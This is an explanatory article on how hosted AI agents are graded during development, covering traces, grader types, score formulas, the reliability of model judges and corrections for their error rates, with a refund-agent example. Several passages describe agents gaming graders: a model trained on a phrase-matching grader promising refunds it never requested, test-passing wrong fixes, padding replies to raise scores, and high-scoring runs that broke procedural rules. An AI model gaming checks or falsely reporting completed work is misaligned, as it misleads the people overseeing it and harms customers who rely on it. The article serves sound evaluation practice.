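# Grading hosted AI agents during development, and whether training on the grades improves their reasoning

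## Hosted agents, traces and graders

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to work on a task over several steps. It can search a database, run code or send a payment, then continue from the result. A hosted agent runs on a provider's platform. The provider supplies the computers, the storage that carries work between steps, and the controls over which tools the agent may use. The customer supplies the tools and the prompt (the model's written instructions).

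Agents fail in ways that nobody can predict from the prompt, so teams test them during development. Checking by hand soon becomes too slow, so graders do most of it. A grader is a program or a language model that turns an agent's output, or the record of its steps, into a score or a pass/fail verdict. Teams can also use these scores to train the underlying model further, so that it produces more of the outputs that scored well. If the scores then rise, the agent may be reasoning better, or it may only be producing more of what the grader scores highly, including outputs that the grader scores highly by mistake.

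### A refund agent and the record of its work

Suppose an online shop builds an agent to handle refunds. The shop's policy allows refunds for damaged goods up to 30 days after delivery. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, gives the order number and asks for the money back. The agent works through five steps:

1. The model receives the message and outputs a request to look up the order.
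2. The order database returns the price, £38, and a delivery date 12 days ago.
3. The model outputs a request to refund £38.
4. The payment system returns a confirmation number.
5. The model writes a reply telling the customer that the money is on its way.

Steps 2 and 4 are tool calls. A language model only produces text, so it cannot pay anyone by itself. It outputs a tool's name and inputs, and the platform runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text.

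Each of the five steps is a span, a single operation such as one model call or one tool call. The trace records the whole run: the messages, the tool calls, their results and any reasoning the model wrote down. It contains information that the final reply lacks. If the payment system had returned an error at step 4 and the model had still written the same reply, the reply would have looked fine, but the customer would not have received the money. Only the trace or the shop's bank account would show the failure.

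Providers define "trace" differently. In OpenAI's *Trace grading*, a guide for developers, a trace is the end-to-end log of an agent's decisions, tool calls and reasoning steps. Amazon uses the term more narrowly. In *evaluate*, the technical reference for Amazon Web Services' scoring function, a trace is one request and its response, and the complete conversation is a "session". If the customer writes again to ask when the money will arrive, Amazon counts two traces in one session.

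This matters when a team decides what a grader should look at. If the agent refunds the kettle after the first message and again after the second, a grader that counts refunds within one Amazon trace finds one each time and passes both. A grader that covers the session finds two. But AWS detects sessions with a timeout, 15 minutes by default, so a customer who comes back after lunch may start a new session.

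To test the agent, the shop writes test cases. A test case is an input together with whatever the agent needs in order to act on it, here the kettle message and a copy of the order database. Most cases also hold a reference answer, which describes what a good result looks like. AWS accepts it in several forms:

- an expected response, which the grader compares with the agent's reply to one request;
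- assertions, which are statements about the session as a whole, such as "the agent refunds £38 once";
- an expected sequence of tools, here the order look-up and then the refund.

The sequence contains only the tools' names, so a refund of £380 would match it as well as a refund of £38. A team that cares about the amount has to put it in an assertion or check it some other way.

The grader returns a number or a label, with a written explanation of the score. AWS also returns a list of any reference material the grader did not use. This list is easy to overlook but worth reading, because a team can get a respectable score without noticing that the grader never used the expected response they supplied.

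### The development loop

Testing an agent is a cycle in which the team collects cases, runs the agent on them, grades the results, reads the failures, changes something and runs the cases again. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025), a primer for managers, summarizes the cycle as specifying what good work is, measuring against it, and improving. ("Evals" is short for evaluations.)

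*Agent Evaluation in Microsoft Copilot Studio is now generally available* (Gilboa, 2026) describes several ways to create cases in Microsoft's tool for building agents without code. A team can write questions by hand, upload a spreadsheet of questions and expected answers, or generate questions from past conversations with customers. The tool can also write ten questions at once from the agent's description and instructions, or up to 100 from the documents the agent draws on and the topics it covers. Generating questions is quick, but they have the same gaps as their source. If the shop's policy document omits gift vouchers, questions based on it will probably omit them too, even though customers will ask about them.

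A test run should resemble real use. In Copilot Studio, the agent runs under a chosen user's identity, with the knowledge sources, tools and connections that user has in production, so a shop testing a refund agent must make sure a test cannot pay out real money.

Reading the failures is the slow part, but traces can show why the agent failed when the grades alone do not. Suppose the agent refunds two orders outside the 30-day limit, and both cases get the same failing grade. In the first trace, the look-up tool returned the date of the latest change to the order record, which was weeks after the delivery, so the order looked newer than it was. In the second, the tool returned the right date, but the model miscounted the days. The shop has to repair the tool in the first case. In the second, it might change the prompt, add a small program to do the date arithmetic, or try a different model.

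Then the team runs the whole set again, including the cases that passed before, because a stricter instruction about the 30-day limit may stop the bad refunds but also lead the agent to refuse a valid refund on day 29. Gilboa recommends rerunning the same saved set whenever a prompt, a knowledge source or a capability changes, so that the results stay comparable. Changing one thing at a time also helps, because a team that swaps the model and rewrites the prompt at once can't tell which change affected the score.

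Test sets can check for regressions or measure capability, and the same score means different things in each. A regression set holds cases the agent already handles, to detect changes that break them. Its pass rate should stay close to 100%, and a fall to 90% is a reason to stop a release. A capability set holds harder cases, such as an order paid partly by card and partly by voucher, with one of three items returned. A pass rate of 30% is acceptable there, because a set the agent already passes cannot show improvement. As the agent improves, cases can move from the capability set to the regression set.

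Testing before release also differs from scoring live traffic. Before release, the team knows the right answers, controls the database and can repeat a case as often as it likes. Live customers ask questions that nobody anticipated and that have no reference answers, so the grader has to rely on the trace and the shop's rules. Live scores also arrive late, so the shop has usually paid a wrong refund by the time the grader flags it. Scoring live traffic is still the best way to find out what the test set lacks, and conversations that went wrong make good new test cases.

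### Three uses of a grade

In the uses described so far, people use the grade to measure the agent and decide what to change. The grade can also go back to the agent while it is still working, so that it can revise its draft until the work passes or the attempts run out. A third use is reinforcement fine-tuning, further training that makes a model's higher-graded outputs more likely. Unlike a revision, which changes one piece of work, this training changes the model and therefore everything it produces afterwards.

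The same grading error does different damage in each use. A grader that passes any reply containing the words "your refund is on its way" will pass one that the agent wrote after the payment failed. A bad output that the grader passes is called a false accept.

If the shop only measures the agent, the false accept inflates the reported score but makes the agent no worse, and somebody who reads a few traces may notice. If the grade triggers revisions, the agent stops at the first draft that contains the phrase, and the customer receives a false promise that another attempt might have corrected. If the shop trains on the grade, training rewards the phrase whether or not the payment went through, so the model may begin to promise refunds without requesting them, and its score would rise.

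A grader that a team has used for revision or training is a poor way to measure whether either worked. The team needs a check that it didn't use for either, such as a human reviewer, a different model, or a held-out test.

### What the platforms offer

Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations scores single operations, request-and-response pairs or entire sessions. Customers can use built-in graders for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, or define their own. The product accepts records in OpenTelemetry, an open format for software logs, and supports agents built with outside frameworks such as LangGraph.

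Microsoft's *Agent evaluators* lists nine built-in graders for Foundry, the company's product for developers. Four grade the outcome of the whole task, which Microsoft calls system evaluation, and five grade individual tool calls, which it calls process evaluation. Three of the four outcome graders are still in preview, including the one for whether the agent completed the task, and Microsoft does not recommend preview features for production work. None of the five tool-call graders is labelled as a preview, but Microsoft advises against using most of them on conversations in which the agent used certain tools, including web search, SharePoint and the code interpreter.

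Copilot Studio, the no-code product, made its agent testing generally available on 31 March 2026. The tool shows each test case as a row and each grading method as a column, and records who ran each test and when. At the time, Gilboa listed support for multi-turn conversations as planned for later.

Anthropic runs agents on its own infrastructure through Claude Managed Agents, which it launched as a public beta. Developers can inspect every tool call and failure in its console. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents* also describes a feature, in research preview at launch, that lets developers set success criteria. The model then grades its own work against the criteria and revises it until the work meets them.

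OpenAI entered this market on 10 September 2026 with a service for building and running cloud agents, announced in *Introducing the Agents API* (2026). OpenAI manages the harness, the software around the model that runs the tools and tracks the work. The Latvian edition of the company's release notes, *Laidiena piezīmes* (2026), describes the service as a public beta that lets customers run agents in OpenAI's isolated environments or connect their own. By then OpenAI was already winding down the product its customers had used for testing.

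### The end of OpenAI Evals

OpenAI offered a fairly complete set of testing tools. Its guide *Agent evals* recommends trace grading for finding errors in a workflow, Datasets, a simpler tool, for building tests, and Evals for larger jobs and for testing other companies' models. The guide is now listed under "Legacy APIs", and OpenAI uses "legacy" for products that no longer receive updates.

On 3 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire Evals. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, existing tests became read-only on 31 October, and the dashboard and programming interface were to shut down on 30 November. The graders that belong to these tests are being retired too. Graders for fine-tuning follow a separate timetable, under which OpenAI will stop accepting new self-serve training jobs from its remaining customers on 6 January 2027. Agent Builder, a tool for assembling agents, had the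 same end date as Evals, though OpenAI had introduced it only in October 2025. The launch post, OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025), now opens with a notice that neither product will be available from 30 November.

*OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026), a news report from the day after that deadline, described the retirement as scheduled for 30 November. This supports the date but does not confirm that OpenAI shut the service down on schedule.

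OpenAI (2026) recommends replacing Evals with Promptfoo, an open-source program that a team runs on its own machines or as part of its release process. Both use test data, prompts, models and scoring criteria. A Promptfoo test is a file that the team can keep beside the agent's code, rather than in OpenAI's dashboard as with Evals, and run on another provider's model.

OpenAI's migration guide has the team rebuild each test by hand. It warns that scores based on text similarity may differ in the new system, and that the team should validate any rebuilt grader, especially one that is a language model, before relying on it to catch regressions. For the refund agent, this means running the new grader on replies whose quality the shop already knows. Otherwise the team could not tell whether a fall from 94% to 89% in the week of the move came from the agent or the grader.

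Gonzales points to a worse possibility, in which a release process still calls the old service, receives no result, and approves the new version anyway. A test that never ran can look much like a pass, whereas a failed test at least appears in the log.

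## How graders turn an agent's output into a score

A grader can produce a score, usually between 0 and 1, by comparing two texts, running a program or asking another language model for a judgement. Each type of grader tends to make different mistakes, and a team that knows them can choose the type whose mistakes do the least harm.

OpenAI's *Graders* specifies four basic types of grader and a formula for combining their scores. Besides retiring these graders, OpenAI scheduled o4-mini, the only model its guide lists for reinforcement fine-tuning, to shut down on 23 October 2026. The specification still works as an example because the grader types remain standard. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes the same types for Foundry, with the same operators for combining scores.

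### Exact string checks

A string check compares a piece of the agent's output with a reference text. The `eq` operation returns 1 if the two match exactly and 0 otherwise, and `ne` does the reverse. `like` returns 1 if the output contains the reference, and `ilike` does the same but ignores case. These checks are fast and inexpensive, and they suit answers with only one acceptable form, such as an order number.

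Exact string checks are often a poor fit for tool calls. OpenAI's example uses two, one on the tool's name and one on its arguments, which are the inputs the model supplies. The arguments arrive as text, so if the reference for the kettle refund is `{"amount": 38.0}` and the model outputs `{"amount": 38}`, `eq` returns 0 even though the customer would get the same £38. OpenAI warns of this problem with 1 and 1.0, and with abbreviated state names. Rounding in computer arithmetic can also cause it. In a sample tool call in Microsoft's *Agent evaluators (preview) (classic)*, the latitude 41.8781 appears as 41.878100000000003. An exact check would reject the call, although the two points are less than a millionth of a millimetre apart.

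Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured how easily answer checkers make this kind of error. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers to maths questions without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop. Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one of them, in its default configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the wrong rejections. Real models don't produce these variants at the same rates, so a team should not expect the same percentages. The checkers Xin tested clean up the text or try to interpret it before comparing answers. A plain `eq` does neither, so it would reject nearly every rewrite.

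The problem may also grow as an agent improves, because *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that rule-based checkers reject correct answers more often as the model they grade gets stronger.

A looser check can accept wrong answers. With `like` and the reference "38", a refund of 380 passes, and so does a reply that reads "I'm sorry, we can't refund the £38." Microsoft's fine-tuning guide defines `like` as containing the reference, but Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI graders* defines it as a pattern match with wildcards. Trying the check on a few answers with known grades takes minutes and shows which definition applies.

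### Text similarity

A text-similarity grader takes the same two inputs and scores how alike they are. The team can set a pass mark, say 0.8, to turn the score into a verdict. OpenAI's specification offers 11 similarity measures. BLEU and ROUGE count the words and short phrases that two texts share. `cosine` compares embeddings, lists of numbers representing each text's meaning. `fuzzy_match` compares characters using the open-source library RapidFuzz.

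The library's basic measure counts the characters that somebody would have to insert or delete to turn one text into the other:

similarity = 1 − (insertions + deletions) / (combined length of the two texts)

OpenAI suggests text similarity as a remedy for the problem with 1 and 1.0. For amounts of money it's a poor one. The reference `{"amount": 38.0}` has 16 characters. The correct output `{"amount": 38}` has 14 and lacks two of them, so it scores 1 − 2/30, or 0.93. The wrong output `{"amount": 380.0}` has one extra character and scores 1 − 1/33, or 0.97. Because the wrong amount scores higher than the right one, no pass mark can accept the correct refund and reject the incorrect one. (OpenAI names the library but not the function it calls, so its own figures may differ.)

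The measure has the same weakness with sentences. If the reference is "The refund was sent.", the wrong reply "The refund was not sent." scores 0.91, while the correct reply "We have paid you back." scores about a third of that.

Text similarity works better where small differences are harmless. In another of OpenAI's examples, a model extracts a person's name and email address. The grader uses a fuzzy match for the name, which tolerates a misspelling, but requires an exact match for the email address because one wrong character would send a message to somebody else.

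### Code that runs a test or inspects the result

A code grader is a program that the team writes. OpenAI's version receives the model's output, including any tool calls, and the test case with its reference answer. It must return a number. For the refund agent, the grader could read the amount from the tool call, convert it to a number and compare it with 38, so 38 and 38.0 would pass and 380 would fail.

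Calculated results also need a tolerance, which can be too strict or too loose. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a grader that rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991. One of the checkers that Xin tested was too loose for large numbers. It allowed a relative difference of 0.01%, so it rejected every off-by-one answer below 10,000 but accepted every one from 10,000 upwards, including 10,001 for 10,000. An average error rate would not show that these mistakes start at 10,000.

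An audit in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) found that checks on scientific output files accepted some wrong answers and rejected some correct ones. Two false accepts were circuit values off by one unit but within the tolerance. All six false rejects were surfaces with the correct shape but a different mesh of triangles or other small faces from the reference.

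For agents that write software, the grader usually runs a set of tests on the new code. Tests only cover the situations their author thought of, so they tend to accept some incorrect code. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an attacker with repeated attempts found a fix known to be wrong that still passed the tests. Ordinary outputs exploit gaps in the tests less often, since the attacker was searching for them. In the same research, however, tests written by a language model were defective 61.9% of the time, rejecting the correct fix.

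A code grader can also check the state that the agent left behind. In Anthropic's example, an agent writes "Your flight has been booked", and the grader checks the database for a reservation rather than relying on the message. For the kettle, it would check the payment records for one refund of £38. This is the best way to catch a false promise of a refund, but the grader needs access to the records. OpenAI's code grader has no network connection, so during training it can check the refund request but not whether the payment went through. Microsoft has a grader in private preview that can call an outside service.

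The timing of the inspection also matters. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark that works out the correct final state by resetting the database and replaying a reference solution, but does not restore the agent's version afterwards. The reset does not affect the first score, because the benchmark records the agent's database beforehand. But the researchers' own software scored each run again after the session ended. By then the database held the reference solution's result, so a failed run could pass.

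Grading code can also crash. OpenAI gives a 0 whenever the program raises an error or returns something other than a number, so the score alone doesn't distinguish a grader failure from a wrong answer. One checker in Xin's audit returned no verdict on 12.7% of the correct answers, but it was right about every correct answer it did judge. The fault was in how the program read its input, but a team that looked only at the pass rate would start loosening the comparison. OpenAI reports grader errors separately from scores, so the team can check.

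### Model graders with a rubric

A model grader sends a second language model the agent's output, a rubric and usually a reference answer. OpenAI's version returns a number and the reasoning steps behind it. If the number falls outside the permitted range, the platform moves it to the nearest limit. Microsoft also offers a version that picks a label from a list, and the team decides which labels count as a pass.

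Model graders suit qualities that can take many acceptable forms, such as whether a reply explains a refusal clearly. They tend to accept too much, though their accuracy varies widely between models and tasks. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) compares several graders on the same maths answers. The strictest rule rejected a correct formula because the model had put it in a box. OpenAI's o3, acting as a model grader, gave credit for answers that contained only some of the required solutions.

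A model grader also has to work from the facts in its prompt. If it has to judge whether an agent followed a shop's refund policy but the prompt doesn't include the policy, it may score the reply against typical refund policies instead. A confident explanation of the score can make this hard to notice. Anthropic recommends letting the grader answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. In OpenAI's system, however, any answer that isn't a number becomes 0, so the agent would get a failing grade because of information missing from the grader's prompt.

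If the agent used a tool that Microsoft's older tool-call grader can't assess, the grader returns a pass and a note that it doesn't support the tool. These cases raise the pass rate unless the team filters them out.

### Combining scores: the security questionnaire

Most tasks have more than one requirement, so platforms let a team combine graders with a formula. In an example from OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a fictional company called Copernicus wants a model to answer questions about its security, such as whether it has a dedicated security team. The model returns a label (`yes`, `no` or `needs review`) and a short explanation.

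A string check compares the label with the reference and returns 1 or 0. A model grader, GPT-4o, scores the explanation as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Its prompt contains the rubric, several scored examples and the full text of the company's security policy. The formula gives the two parts equal weight:

score = 0.5 × label + 0.5 × explanation

One question asks whether Copernicus encrypts data in transit (as it travels over a network). The policy mentions encryption only for stored data, so the correct label is `needs review`. Suppose the model picks this label, but its only explanation is "all data is protected with encryption". In the scored examples, that sentence gets 0.25 because it is vague. The label and explanation each count for half, so the total is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625.

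If the model picks `yes`, but its explanation omits only a minor detail and correctly states that the policy covers stored data, the label earns 0 and the explanation earns 0.75. The total score is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375.

The team could multiply the two scores instead:

| Label | Explanation score | Sum (0.5 each) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| Correct | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
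| Correct | 0.00 | 0.500 | 0.00 |
| Wrong | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.00 |
| Wrong | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.00 |

The sum rewards each part separately, so a correct label earns 0.5 even if the explanation is nonsense, and a better explanation earns more even if the label is wrong. The product equals the explanation score when the label is correct and 0 when it is wrong. Taking the smaller of the two scores with `min` would give the same results as the product here, because the label score is always 0 or 1.

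If customers will act on the label, multiplying the label and explanation scores is closer to what the company wants than adding them. However, the product is 0 for every wrong label, whether the explanation was nearly right or entirely made up, so a model that rarely picks the correct label would get almost no information from training on it. The sum still gives the better explanation a higher score. For testing, a pass mark above 0.5 makes the sum strict enough to require a correct label, because a wrong label can never score more than 0.5.

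The choice of formula can change results a great deal. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, object to scores that let a strength in one area make up for a violation in another. They instead fail any run that fails one of six checks, which they call gates. They tested three models on τ-bench, which simulates airline and retail customer service. Under the benchmark's own rule, the models completed between 18% and 58% of tasks on all four attempts. With the gates, this fell to between 2% and 24%, and the ranking of the models changed. GPT-5 did the checking, so the exact size of the fall depends on how well it judges.

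In OpenAI's example, the model grader receives the reference explanation and the model's explanation, but not the question or the label. If the model answers `yes` and then explains why the matter needs review, neither formula measures the contradiction. Adding the question and the label to the grader's prompt, and a line about consistency to the rubric, would fix this.

### Partial credit and guessable labels

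Splitting a score into parts gives partial credit for incomplete work. Anthropic recommends this, using the example of a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund. This agent is better than one that fails immediately, but a pass/fail grade would give both the same score. OpenAI also advises using a score that rises gradually as answers improve, because small improvements can then influence training.

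Partial credit can score a worse mistake higher if the parts being scored are badly chosen. In OpenAI's tool-call example, the correct tool name earns half the score and the correct arguments earn the other half. An agent that refunds £380 for a £38 kettle would get 0.5 for choosing the right tool, while an agent that refunds nothing would get 0, even though the shop would much prefer the second mistake.

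Averaging partial scores can hide whether an agent finishes its tasks. An agent that scores 0.6 on all ten test cases has the same average as one that scores 1 on six and 0 on four, but the first may never finish a refund, while the second finishes most of them. Counting complete passes is better for deciding whether to release an agent, and partial scores are more useful for training and for finding where the agent goes wrong.

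A label with few possible values is a weak test because a model can often guess it correctly. With three labels, random guesses are right a third of the time, and guessing is easier still when one label is more common than the others. Of the six sample questions that OpenAI gives for the Copernicus example, four have the answer `yes`, two have `needs review` and none has `no`. A model that always outputs `yes` with a worthless explanation would get four labels right and average 0.33 under the sum, but 0 under the product. The questions are only an illustration, but a real set about a well-run company would probably lean towards `yes` too.

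OpenAI recommends making tasks "guess-proof", because a lucky guess earns the model a reward despite incorrect reasoning. A team can divide broad labels into narrower ones or ask for an open-ended answer. The refund agent, for instance, could return the delivery date, the days since delivery and the rule that applies, instead of only "refund" or "refuse". A code grader can check all three.

### What the score leaves out

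Graders often miss side effects. OpenAI's tool-call example reads only the first tool call, so a correct refund followed by a second, unwanted one would get full marks. A state check has the same problem if it only looks for the expected refund. The evaluator in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) therefore also rejects duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects. But a database check can't detect every violation. One of the paper's tasks forbids the agent from revealing a hotel's confidential classification, which requires a separate check of what the agent wrote.

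*Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs with perfect scores for their final results and found that 48 had broken at least one procedural rule. Not all of these violations would worry a customer. One common violation was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. The instructions prohibited this, but it doesn't necessarily affect the result.

Reference answers also go out of date. If the shop extends its refund period from 30 days to 45, string checks and code graders will mark correct refunds as wrong until somebody updates the test cases. A model grader with the old policy in its prompt will make the same mistake and give a plausible reason for it.

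The hardest quality to grade is whether the agent's reasoning was sound. Suppose the agent miscounts the days since the kettle's delivery and gets 15 instead of 12. Both numbers are within the 30-day limit, so the refund is correct and every grader that looks only at the result will pass it. Gupta and Joshi point out that this pass is a false accept if the team meant to reward valid reasoning, but is right if the team meant to reward only a correct answer.

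The inputs OpenAI documents for its graders include the reply and the tool calls but not the model's private reasoning. A model grader can assess a written explanation, as in the Copernicus example, but an explanation that fits the answer may not describe how the model reached it. Better test cases can help reveal faulty reasoning. For example, an agent that counts three days too many will handle the kettle case correctly but refuse a valid refund on day 29.

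## How reliable language models are as graders

A language model used as a grader can give a wrong verdict, and it can give different verdicts on the same agent's work. A team can measure both problems by running the grader on outputs that people have already judged.

### Microsoft's test of its own graders

Microsoft ran a test of this kind on four of the graders in Foundry, and kaiqi reported the results on the company's blog in *Evaluating AI Agents* (2026). The researchers generated 600 conversations, totaling 3,378 turns, in which an agent answered questions about places using ten map and weather functions. Every agent ran on gpt-4o-mini, but the researchers wrote different instructions to make some agents excellent, some average and some bad. Some of the simulated users asked clear questions, and others left out details such as which city they meant.

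The four graders assessed whether the agent understood and fulfilled the user's request (intent resolution), called tools correctly, followed its instructions, and gave a relevant reply. Each grader's rubric is applied by a language model, called the judge model, which can be changed. Microsoft used five judge models, all from OpenAI: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano. Seven human experts graded with the same rubrics.

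The researchers set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, to 0. The scores still varied. They ran the intent grader 100 times on one input with each judge model, and it gave these scores out of 5:

| Judge model | Runs scoring 3 | Runs scoring 4 | Runs scoring 5 | Pass rate if the pass mark is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 60% |
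| gpt-4.1-mini | 4 | 34 | 62 | 96% |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 48 | 52 | 0 | 52% |
| gpt-4o | 14 | 69 | 17 | 86% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0 | 90 | 10 | 100% |

kaiqi's explanation is that a model may find two scores almost equally probable, so tiny differences in the hardware or software decide between them. How much this matters depends on the pass mark. If a 3 is enough, all 500 runs pass. If the team requires a 4, gpt-4.1 fails the same reply two times in five.

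This input was probably unusually hard to score, and most replies would get steadier scores. The variance of gpt-4.1's scores on it was 0.24, whereas the study reports a within-model variance of 0.091 for one version of the intent grader and 0.061 for another.

The experts did not always agree with each other either. They gave the same pass/fail verdict 89–93% of the time, and the same score on the five-point scale 60–70% of the time. On relevance and tool calls, the leading judge models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed among themselves. On intent resolution they did worse, partly because they struggled to decide between partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring. Microsoft tested two versions of that grader:

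| Intent grader | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human experts, pass/fail | 66.0% | 75.7% |
| Precision | 61.6% | 90.5% |
| Recall | 83.3% | 62.2% |
| Agreement between judge models, pass/fail | 75.6% | 88.9% |
| Agreement between judge models, five-point scale | 58.7% | 69.9% |

(The post's text sets the 75.6% beside the experts' rate of agreement, as if it measured how well models match people. The table lists it as agreement between models.)

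Assuming "positive" means a pass, precision is the share of the grader's passes that the experts also passed, and recall is the share of the experts' passes that the grader also passed. Version 2 is much stricter. The experts nearly always agree with its passes, but it rejects more than a third of the replies they considered good.

The first three rows also allow a rough estimate of how often each version passes a bad reply, which the table omits. The figures are consistent with each other if about half the replies were good. In that case, version 1 passed about half of the bad replies, and version 2 passed fewer than one in ten.

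Whether that is an improvement depends on how the team uses the verdicts. A shop deciding whether to release a refund agent would prefer version 2, because a bad reply that the grader accepts can reach a customer, though its staff would spend a lot of time reading good replies marked as failures. For a shop that wants a quick list of its agent's best replies, version 2 would leave out many of them.

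The study's conversations are synthetic and cover one narrow subject, and its judge models are several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The method still applies, and a team can repeat it in an afternoon with its own grader and a few dozen labelled replies.

### Damaging good answers on purpose

Human labels are slow to collect, and a good agent produces few failures to label. The team behind Copilot Studio gets around this by making the failures itself. Microsoft's *Who evaluates the evaluators?* describes the method in five steps:

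1. Define a test agent with a clear scope, such as handling refunds.
2. Generate realistic questions for it.
3. Generate a good reply to each question.
4. Damage some of the replies, each in one specific way, and record what changed.
5. Run the grader on the mixture of damaged and intact replies.

Because the team knows which replies it damaged, it can measure the share of damaged replies that the grader flags and the share of intact replies that the grader accepts. Microsoft calls these the true positive rate and the true negative rate. "Positive" here means that the grader found a problem. Many papers on model graders instead use it for a correct answer, so readers should check the definition before comparing rates from different sources.

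Suppose the shop takes 200 good replies and damages 100 of them. It changes the refund amount in 50 and deletes the sentence about when the money will arrive from another 50. The grader flags 48 of the wrong amounts but only 22 of the missing dates. It catches 70% overall, but the separate figures are more useful because the shop can see from them that the grader handles amounts well and that the rubric needs a line about dates.

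The method assumes that the undamaged replies are good, although a model wrote them, and that deliberate damage resembles the mistakes the agent makes by itself. Changed amounts are easy to create and fairly easy to spot. A grader that catches all of them may still miss a fluent explanation based on a misreading of the policy, which is harder to imitate. Microsoft usually combines damaged replies with human-labelled ones. Its post gives no measured rates for Copilot Studio's graders, so customers who want them have to run the test themselves.

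### Correcting for a known error rate

A team that knows how often its grader is wrong can estimate the agent's true pass rate from the observed one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains the reasoning behind this estimate for pass/fail verdicts.

Suppose the grader passes 90% of good replies and 20% of bad ones. If 70 out of 100 replies are good, it passes 63 of those and 6 of the 30 bad ones, which makes 69. In general:

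observed rate = 0.9 × true rate + 0.2 × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2)

An observed rate of 69% therefore means a true rate of (0.69 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 70%.

In this example the correction changes almost nothing, because the 7 good replies that the grader rejects nearly balance the 6 bad ones that it passes. At other true rates the errors don't balance:

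| True pass rate | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|
| 30% | 41% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 70% | 69% |
| 90% | 83% |

The grader makes weak agents look better than they are and strong agents look worse. It also understates improvements. If the shop raises its agent's true pass rate by ten points, the observed rate rises by only seven, and the team may decide that the change wasn't worth making.

### When the correction fails

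The formula divides by the gap between the grader's pass rates on good and bad replies, here 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so a smaller gap magnifies any error in the observed rate more. A grader that passes 60% of good replies and 50% of bad ones has a gap of 0.1, so an error of one point in the observed rate becomes ten points in the corrected one. By the rough estimate above, Microsoft's first intent grader has a gap of about 0.3 and its second about 0.55. Correcting the second grader's rate therefore magnifies errors less, even though that grader rejects many more good replies.

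The two pass rates are also estimates. Suppose the shop measured them on 50 good and 50 bad replies, then ran the grader on 500 new ones. The raw 69% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, based on the 500 replies alone. The corrected 70% also depends on the 100 labelled replies, which widens its margin to about 11 points. Reporting 70% without that margin would make it look more precise than it is.

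A more serious problem arises when the agent changes, because the correction assumes that the grader makes errors on the new replies at the same rate as on the labelled ones. If a new prompt makes the agent's bad replies more persuasive, the grader might pass 40% of them instead of 20%. The true pass rate is still 70%, but the observed rate rises to 75%, and the formula converts this to 79%. The shop would then report a nine-point improvement when the true pass rate had not changed. Training an agent on the grader's scores can cause the same kind of change.

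*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against using one set of labels for several models by default. A team that does so should justify it and report how much the grader's accuracy differs between the models. The paper also warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a small error remaining after correction can put the wrong one ahead.

The formula sometimes gives an impossible answer. For example, it corrects an observed rate of 15% to −7%. A small negative result may be due to chance, but a large one means the error rates no longer apply and the shop should measure them again.

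Even when the correction works, it applies only to a total. The shop can use it to estimate that about 6 of its 69 passes are false accepts, but not to identify which 6. This is useful for reporting a score, but it doesn't help an agent that revises a draft based on that draft's verdict.

### Order, length and a model's own output

Some errors are systematic. For example, when a grader compares two outputs, the order in which it reads them can change the result. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on safety research proposals and found that swapping the two proposals moved the models' stated probability of preferring one of them by up to 25 percentage points. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and average the results. This removes the advantage of position but does not improve the grader's judgment. In the same test, models that were more sensitive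 to order also tended to be less accurate, even after averaging.

A grader may also prefer longer answers whether or not the extra words help. The Copilot Studio method can test for this if the team pads the replies instead of damaging them. The shop could add two polite but empty sentences to each of 50 replies and grade both versions. If the padded versions score higher, the agent can raise its score by writing more.

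Models' preference for their own output has received more attention. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models each ranked eight answers to each medical question, including one the model had written itself. Every model favoured its own answer, placing it on average 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). Neither answer quality, presentation order nor knowledge of which model wrote each answer explained the effect.

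A shift of about one place didn't hide large differences in quality. Claude Opus 5 came first in 69.3% of all judgements, and two Qwen models came last by a wide margin. But the other models in the top six were close enough that a shift of one place could easily change their order.

Other measurements of self-preference vary more between models. *UDA* (2025) found that on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, judge models' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% lower to 90% higher than other judges' ratings. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports a bias close to zero for three capable models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4-Fast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about as good at telling strong answers from weak ones, but it marked its own answers down, with a bias score of −0.229, where 0 means no preference. A stronger judge model is therefore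 not necessarily fairer. A model that reasons at length before it answers isn't necessarily fairer either, since *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found the bias in reasoning models too.

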